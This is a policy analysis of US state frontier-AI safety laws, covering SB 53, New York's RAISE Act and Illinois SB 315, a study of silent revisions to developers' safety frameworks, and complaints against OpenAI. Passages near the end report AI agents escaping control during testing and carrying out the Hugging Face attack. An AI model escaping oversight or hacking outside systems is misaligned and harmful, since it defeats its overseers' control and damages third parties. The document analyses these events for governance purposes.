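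The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the entire original text. Its drafters also borrowed their reasons for the law from California. Both laws begin with findings that the major developers "have already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that not all of them disclose enough. New York's legislators secured some differences. Developers must describe their practices "in detail", repeat violations can cost $3 million, and a new state office, which large developers pay for, oversees the law.

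Illinois followed within months. Its Senate used a floor amendment to replace the text of SB 315 with a new act and passed it on 21 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The House agreed eight days later, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes it as modelled on the laws in California and New York. But Illinois added the annual independent audit that the other two states had dropped.

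### What survived

The table compares the main provisions of each bill with what developers were doing before any of these laws applied to them.

| Provision | Already practised? | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, by twelve companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Public report on each new model | Yes, as system cards | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
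| Incident reports to the state | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes, fewer incidents | Yes, fewer incidents | Yes, fewer incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | Partly, through general employment law | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third-party audit | No, though outsiders tested some models | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Most frameworks promised something similar | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
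| Shutdown capability | Partly, for models on a company's own servers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Checks on computing customers | Not for this purpose | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The most obvious explanation is that legislators required what developers were already doing. This fits the rules on frameworks and on reports about new models very well. Under SB 53, a developer that puts the required information in its system card has complied, so the largest developers could carry on much as before. The explanation also fits the checks on computing customers, which had no precedent and were not revived in any later bill.

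But prior practice doesn't explain why all three laws require incident reports, which developers had avoided. It also doesn't explain why a ban on unreasonably risky releases did not survive, since most published frameworks and the Seoul pledge already included a similar promise. Companies seem to have been willing to make this promise as long as they decided when its conditions applied. SB 53 can still enforce such a promise indirectly if the company has written it into its framework in firm terms.

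The burden on developers explains more of the table. Frameworks, model reports and whistleblower notices take some staff time. A ban on release could keep an entire product off the market, and audits require a developer to open its files to outsiders. Incident reporting also fits this pattern, but only after legislators narrowed the definition of an incident. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered some incidents that only increased the risk of a disaster, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. OpenAI would arguably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under either text. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that hurt someone, so a developer may go years without having to file a report.

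Cost explains the failure of the shutdown requirement less well, because SB 1047 applied it only to copies the developer controlled, and any company can switch off its own servers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics still called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Estimates of a provision's cost also depend partly on who complained about it, so cost and opposition are hard to separate.

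Whether officials can check compliance from documents strongly affected what hospital mandates achieved, but it mattered less in deciding which AI safety practices became law. An official can see whether a company has published a framework but can't easily test whether it could shut down every copy of a model. However, California and New York dropped audits, which produce reports that officials can check, and kept incident reporting, even though a company that conceals an incident leaves them no document to check.

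Ready-made text better explains why the laws look alike than what they contain. By 2025, drafters could have copied full legal wording from SB 1047 on audits, shutdown and checks on computing customers, but they mostly didn't. The threshold of 10^26 training operations was easier to borrow. It came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, and is now in the laws of three states. CSIS reports that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models had exceeded it. The threshold spread much as the CDC's opioid dose figures did, because legislators could copy it without judging each case.

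The same experts also worked on several of these texts. Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 before working on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of the code's working group on transparency. This overlap helps explain why similar ideas came up in Sacramento and Brussels at about the same time, but not which ideas became law. The California report recommended outside evaluation, and the legislature still dropped the audits.

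No disaster led to SB 53 or RAISE, so a safety practice can become law without a triggering event, although the death of Rory Staunton shows how quickly such an event can lead to a rule. Events had more effect in 2026. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April, and shortly afterward Illinois passed SB 315 and the White House changed course on testing.

These comparisons are weak evidence because the bills weren't independent. New York and Illinois both worked from SB 53, so California's decisions in September 2025 account for much of what the table shows. CSIS suggests that the final, less controversial version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on the bills that followed.

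### Why Illinois kept the audit

The audit requirement is the clearest exception to this pattern. Hardly any developer had commissioned a yearly audit of its compliance with a safety framework, industry had defeated the requirement in two states, and the audits will cost money. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the requirement a significant step beyond the other laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material but may have to read it on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

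Some of the Illinois law's wording comes from SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required auditors to assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" and the lead auditor to sign the report. Two years later, the Illinois law included both requirements in nearly the same words. The drafters may have taken them from SB 1047 directly or through a later bill. Another Illinois proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also included third-party audits.

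The clause's origin doesn't explain why it passed. The audit may have become easier to accept. Illinois auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law, including its own framework, but don't have to judge whether the framework is good. By 2026 the largest developers also had to produce most of the same documents for California, so the extra work was smaller than it would have been in 2024. The delay until 2028 probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because California dropped audits that wouldn't have started until 2030. Concern about Mythos may also have weakened the opposition. Without an account of the negotiations, these are only plausible guesses.

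Illinois's audit requirement alone may be enough to make audits normal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, since developers sell the same models everywhere. Illinois lets developers comply with its law by following a federal one instead, but only if the federal law requires equivalent audits. California's similar option covers only incident reports.

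### Pressure from Washington

For most of this period, the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. The White House's AI Action Plan that July suggested limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules. An executive order in December set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws.

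None of this stopped the three states from finishing their laws. It may even have strengthened the case for a common text, because the administration's main argument for overriding state laws was that they differed from one another. Hochul's insistence on California's wording weakened that argument.

Mythos changed the federal position more than any state law had. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke publicly of requiring proof that powerful models were safe before release. The June order called only for voluntary testing, but the export controls of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw two models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), Anthropic restored both on 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

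The federal government had kept two models off the market for 19 days, something neither California nor New York had been willing to write into law. There were no published criteria for developers to meet in advance, and no framework or code of practice played any part. Anthropic had earlier limited access to Mythos voluntarily. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have decided differently.

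Congress has since moved closer to the states' approach. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its section on frontier models has the same core duties as the state laws, adds independent verification organisations like those Virginia and Connecticut had recently adopted, and would block state laws on AI development for three years.

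Developers are also writing bills. In October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, and it let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The company had supported SB 53 and published its own proposal for legislators in 2025, so its interest in drafting the rules was already public, but a confidential bill is harder for others to comment on.

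### Industry's own rules, or sensible codification?

The history of these laws supports two readings. Companies may have weakened the rules until they required only what the companies were already doing. Or legislators may have sensibly started with practices that developers had shown to be workable and left out ideas that nobody had tried.

There is strong evidence for the industry's influence. The committee admitted that it had narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents, and City & State New York attributes the changes to pressure from wealthy AI developers. Some of the cuts are also hard to defend as caution about untested ideas. Lowering the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million doesn't make a framework more workable. For a developer that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with fines of up to 3% in the EU. Experience with frameworks also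 gives no reason to protect employees but not contractors, since a contractor who notices a danger knows as much about it as an employee does.

Critics sometimes underrate the case that lawmakers codified safety practices sensibly. The expert group worked between the two bills, and SB 53 followed much of its advice. The law also contains duties that developers hadn't taken on voluntarily, and it probably requires more than they would have if they had written it themselves. Developers must report serious incidents and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They can't punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. SB 53 also includes security measures, such as protecting model weights, that CSIS found missing from Anthropic's 2025 proposal.

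There were also good reasons to be wary of SB 1047's more ambitious duties. Officials had no experience judging whether a model's risk was unreasonable, so they could have blocked useful models or approved dangerous ones. Advocates of quick action can reply that nobody will gain that experience until a law requires such judgments.

The argument for codification is weak where it calls these practices "tested". Developers had shown that they could write frameworks and publish system cards, but nobody had shown that either made a disaster less likely, and Stelling and her colleagues had given most of the frameworks low marks. In a similar case, Ontario's hospitals adopted a checklist that had worked elsewhere, but their patients did little better.

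Audits do little to distinguish the two readings, because they were both costly and untried. The cuts to fines and to contractors' protection are better evidence of industry influence, and the survival of incident reporting is better evidence that legislators had some independence. But the industry won a narrower definition of an incident, and the first big incident fell outside it. In November, Newsom recommended that California widen its reporting rules, which would bring the law part of the way back towards the bill he vetoed.

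## What happens to a commitment after the law refers to it

California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer can change the framework. A company that has promised outside testing of every model could change "will test" to "may test" and then skip the tests without violating its framework. Such a law therefore gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments.

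California and the EU both regulate revisions to safety frameworks, though lightly. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, lists failing to update the framework among the violations that could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Companies that signed the EU's code must review their framework at least once a year and send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

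Zhu points out that a company can meet these duties without identifying each promise it has changed. California also sets no minimum standard that a weakened framework must still meet, whereas the AI Office can object that a framework no longer satisfies the AI Act. The 30 days may also leave a gap, since a company could loosen its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. A court might well hold the company to the version on its website at release, though.

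### The silent revision rate

Zhu's study, from September 2026, measured how much an outsider could learn about a revision from the company's own explanation of it. It worked like this:

1. Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, 43 in all, and whatever each company had published to explain its revisions.
2. For twelve revisions by seven developers, Zhu matched each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one, then looked for commitments that had no predecessor. This produced 710 entries. A commitment could be as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".
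3. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result.
4. Zhu sorted the material changes into announced, partly announced and silent. "Partly announced" means that the company mentioned that kind of commitment but not what had happened to it.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's explanation doesn't identify. There are two versions, because people can disagree about whether a vague mention is enough:

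- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

When Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, 56 of the 61 commitments stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new, which makes five material changes. Anthropic published a redline, a copy that marks every edit, and all five changes appear in it, so both rates are 0 ÷ 5, or zero.

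Zhu then set the redline aside and used only Anthropic's changelog and version history. From these, Zhu could identify three of the five changes. A fourth, about how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, was mentioned without its direction. The fifth, which affects when a risk report must cover a model that Anthropic uses only internally, was missing. Without the redline, the strict rate would have been (1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 40%, and the lenient rate 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

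### What the companies left out

Companies explained eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Zhu found that companies announced 140 of the changes, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The share of unannounced changes is 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) under the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, and 30% (26% to 35%) under the lenient measure, which does not.

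| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
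| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025 to 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No explanation | No explanation |

Long explanations didn't help much. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision, but readers still couldn't identify 58 of the 86 changes by the strict reading. Readers missed a slightly smaller share of changes when companies listed them than when companies described them in prose (61% against 70%), but with eight revisions that difference could easily be chance.

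Zhu found no explanation for xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes six months after SB 53 took effect. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of a breach, and the company may have published a justification that Zhu didn't find.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Another 173 changes added new commitments. Counting those, the 230 are a little under half of all material changes, so the 75% doesn't measure how much weaker the frameworks became overall. Meta's revision, for example, added far more commitments than it loosened.

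By the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. By the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, and the gap nearly disappears. Companies seem to have mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but described the weakenings more vaguely.

Google DeepMind's 2025 revision of its safety framework made one threshold vaguer. The old version set it at AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped its promise to keep enabling outside research and government access for model releases. The new framework had only an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's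 changelog mentioned the change.

The coding is the weakest part of the study. A Claude model did the first pass, though its maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies whose frameworks it coded. Zhu, who had also written the rules and the hypothesis, then settled the disputed cases alone. Two other Claude models coded a sample, and their agreement with Zhu on what counted as announced was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions. Zhu's corrections cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, so that figure depends heavily on one person's judgement. They moved the strict rate only from 67% to 64%.

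When Zhu counted by section instead of by commitment, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has measured these rates for other kinds of corporate policy, so we can't tell whether AI developers are unusually quiet. The finding that most changes to existing commitments loosen them is more robust, and it held when Zhu dropped any one company.

### Secrecy, decoupling or drift

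Zhu tests two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One is structural secrecy, a term from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. People in a large organisation specialise and nobody sees the whole, so the person who writes the changelog leaves out changes they don't know about. Under this explanation, the changelog should omit strengthened and weakened promises about equally often.

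The other explanation is decoupling. An organisation that keeps a policy for show would advertise the promises it adds and say less about the ones it loosens. Zhu concludes that the pattern fits decoupling better, because weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight explained revisions. But this conclusion rests on the strict reading, and Zhu accepts a more innocent possibility, that the people who write changelogs are simply keen on the new parts. Zhu also compares documents only with other documents, so the study can't show whether engineers ignore the policy, which is what decoupling usually means.

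In what Vaughan calls "normalisation of deviance", people depart from a safety rule without needing to hide it, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. In the years before *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers openly recorded damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and each safe flight made the next launch easier to approve. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are on a similar path because they face commercial pressure and weak outside oversight, information gets stuck between teams, and every release without a catastrophe looks like proof that the precautions were sufficient.

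This fits the announced weakenings better than decoupling does. Meta's changelog openly records that its measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its unilateral promise to pause. Outsiders then check a company against each new version of its framework, so an auditor in Illinois in 2028 won't consider commitments the company deleted in 2026.

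But the argument is an analogy from three disasters (the others are Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX), and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can't show how often drift ends badly. Some of the loosened rules may also have been bad, since a company writing thresholds in 2023 for models nobody had built yet would probably get some wrong. The two papers also aren't fully independent, since Zhu thanks Barkett for early discussion.

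### Separate documents for regulators

Some developers now keep a separate document for legal compliance alongside their original policy. Anthropic issued its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and had revised it three times by July 2026. In it Anthropic promises a changelog as well as the justification that California requires. But by the time Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the website that hosts the current one, so readers can't check the changelog against them. According to one entry, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models", but the entry doesn't show whether the tiers became stricter.

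Commitments can also move between the two documents. In its older policy, Anthropic promised to develop plans for security audits, including tests by "industry-renowned" outside experts. It dropped this passage in version 3.0. The compliance framework includes a more general statement that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic did not connect the two passages in its explanation of version 3.0.

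Companies have a decent reason to keep a voluntary policy separate from the legally binding document. If every ambitious promise carried a legal penalty, they would make fewer of them, and a separate policy leaves room to aim higher than the law. But outsiders may not know which document a company has to obey, and that question is at the centre of the accusations against OpenAI.

### Accusations under SB 53

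In February 2026 the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and its Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such models. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

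Zhu's method would miss this way of changing a commitment, because OpenAI gave its reading of the framework in another document and left the framework's text unchanged. OpenAI may be right about what its drafters meant, but a promise doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can decide what it means on the day it releases a model.

In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then published no tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three breaches in the year. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation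 of its approach. It had assessed the models under that framework, which has no category for loss of control.

The September accusation is easier to check because it depends on whether the published reports include the tiers, not on how someone reads an ambiguous phrase. OpenAI could still argue that it assigned tiers internally, or that the framework didn't oblige it to publish them. California's Attorney General declined in February to confirm or deny an investigation, and no SB 53 penalty seems to have followed either accusation.

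The first page of the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, not SB 53. The complaint describes something close to full decoupling. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while for weeks it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

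OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these claims.

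Unfair-competition penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. But the state is also asking for any profits from the alleged conduct, which could be worth much more, and for a court order to change how OpenAI works. The unfair-competition law also bans "unlawful" practices, so the state might still use it to bring SB 53 into the case.

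### Does the legal minimum become the norm?

The clearest evidence that a law can weaken a voluntary commitment is a small change by Microsoft. Its 2025 framework promised a discussion every six months about how to improve the document. After the EU's code set an interval of twelve months, the 2026 version promised a discussion at least that often. Microsoft's changelog explains that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

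xAI may be another case. Until June 2026 its condition for deploying a model was that the model be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. That was a feeble standard, but an outsider could check it. The new text refers to criteria for acceptable "systemic risk", the AI Act's term, and gives no number.

The law is a poor explanation for most of the weakening, though. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards. Anthropic had already softened its pause commitment in October 2024, just after California's governor vetoed the state's first bill. Competition explains some of the changes better. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones, and in version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development under conditions that include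 having a clear lead over competitors. Companies may also have been preparing for laws they expected, which would make the before-and-after comparison less informative.

The legal minimum may rise. Constantin notes that OpenAI opposed SB 53 and later asked California to strengthen it. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Wiener now says it was a mistake that SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a first step, meant to produce evidence for better rules later. If so, it matters a great deal that companies don't quietly rewrite the evidence. Zhu proposes making them list every material change and its direction. A redline would do most of this with almost no effort, though readers would have to work out for themselves which edits matter.

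Two decisions in late 2026 are evidence against the idea that companies lower their safety practices to the legal minimum. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

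No statute required either decision, but both companies were under legal pressure. California had opened its investigation of OpenAI that September, and releasing a model that failed the company's own tests might have breached its framework, which SB 53 makes binding. The federal government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

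In February, Anthropic removed its unilateral promise to pause, but in November it delayed its own training. Its written policy became looser while its conduct, at least in this instance, became more cautious, which is the reverse of decoupling. Others could have held Anthropic to the old promise, but the company can end the delay whenever it likes.
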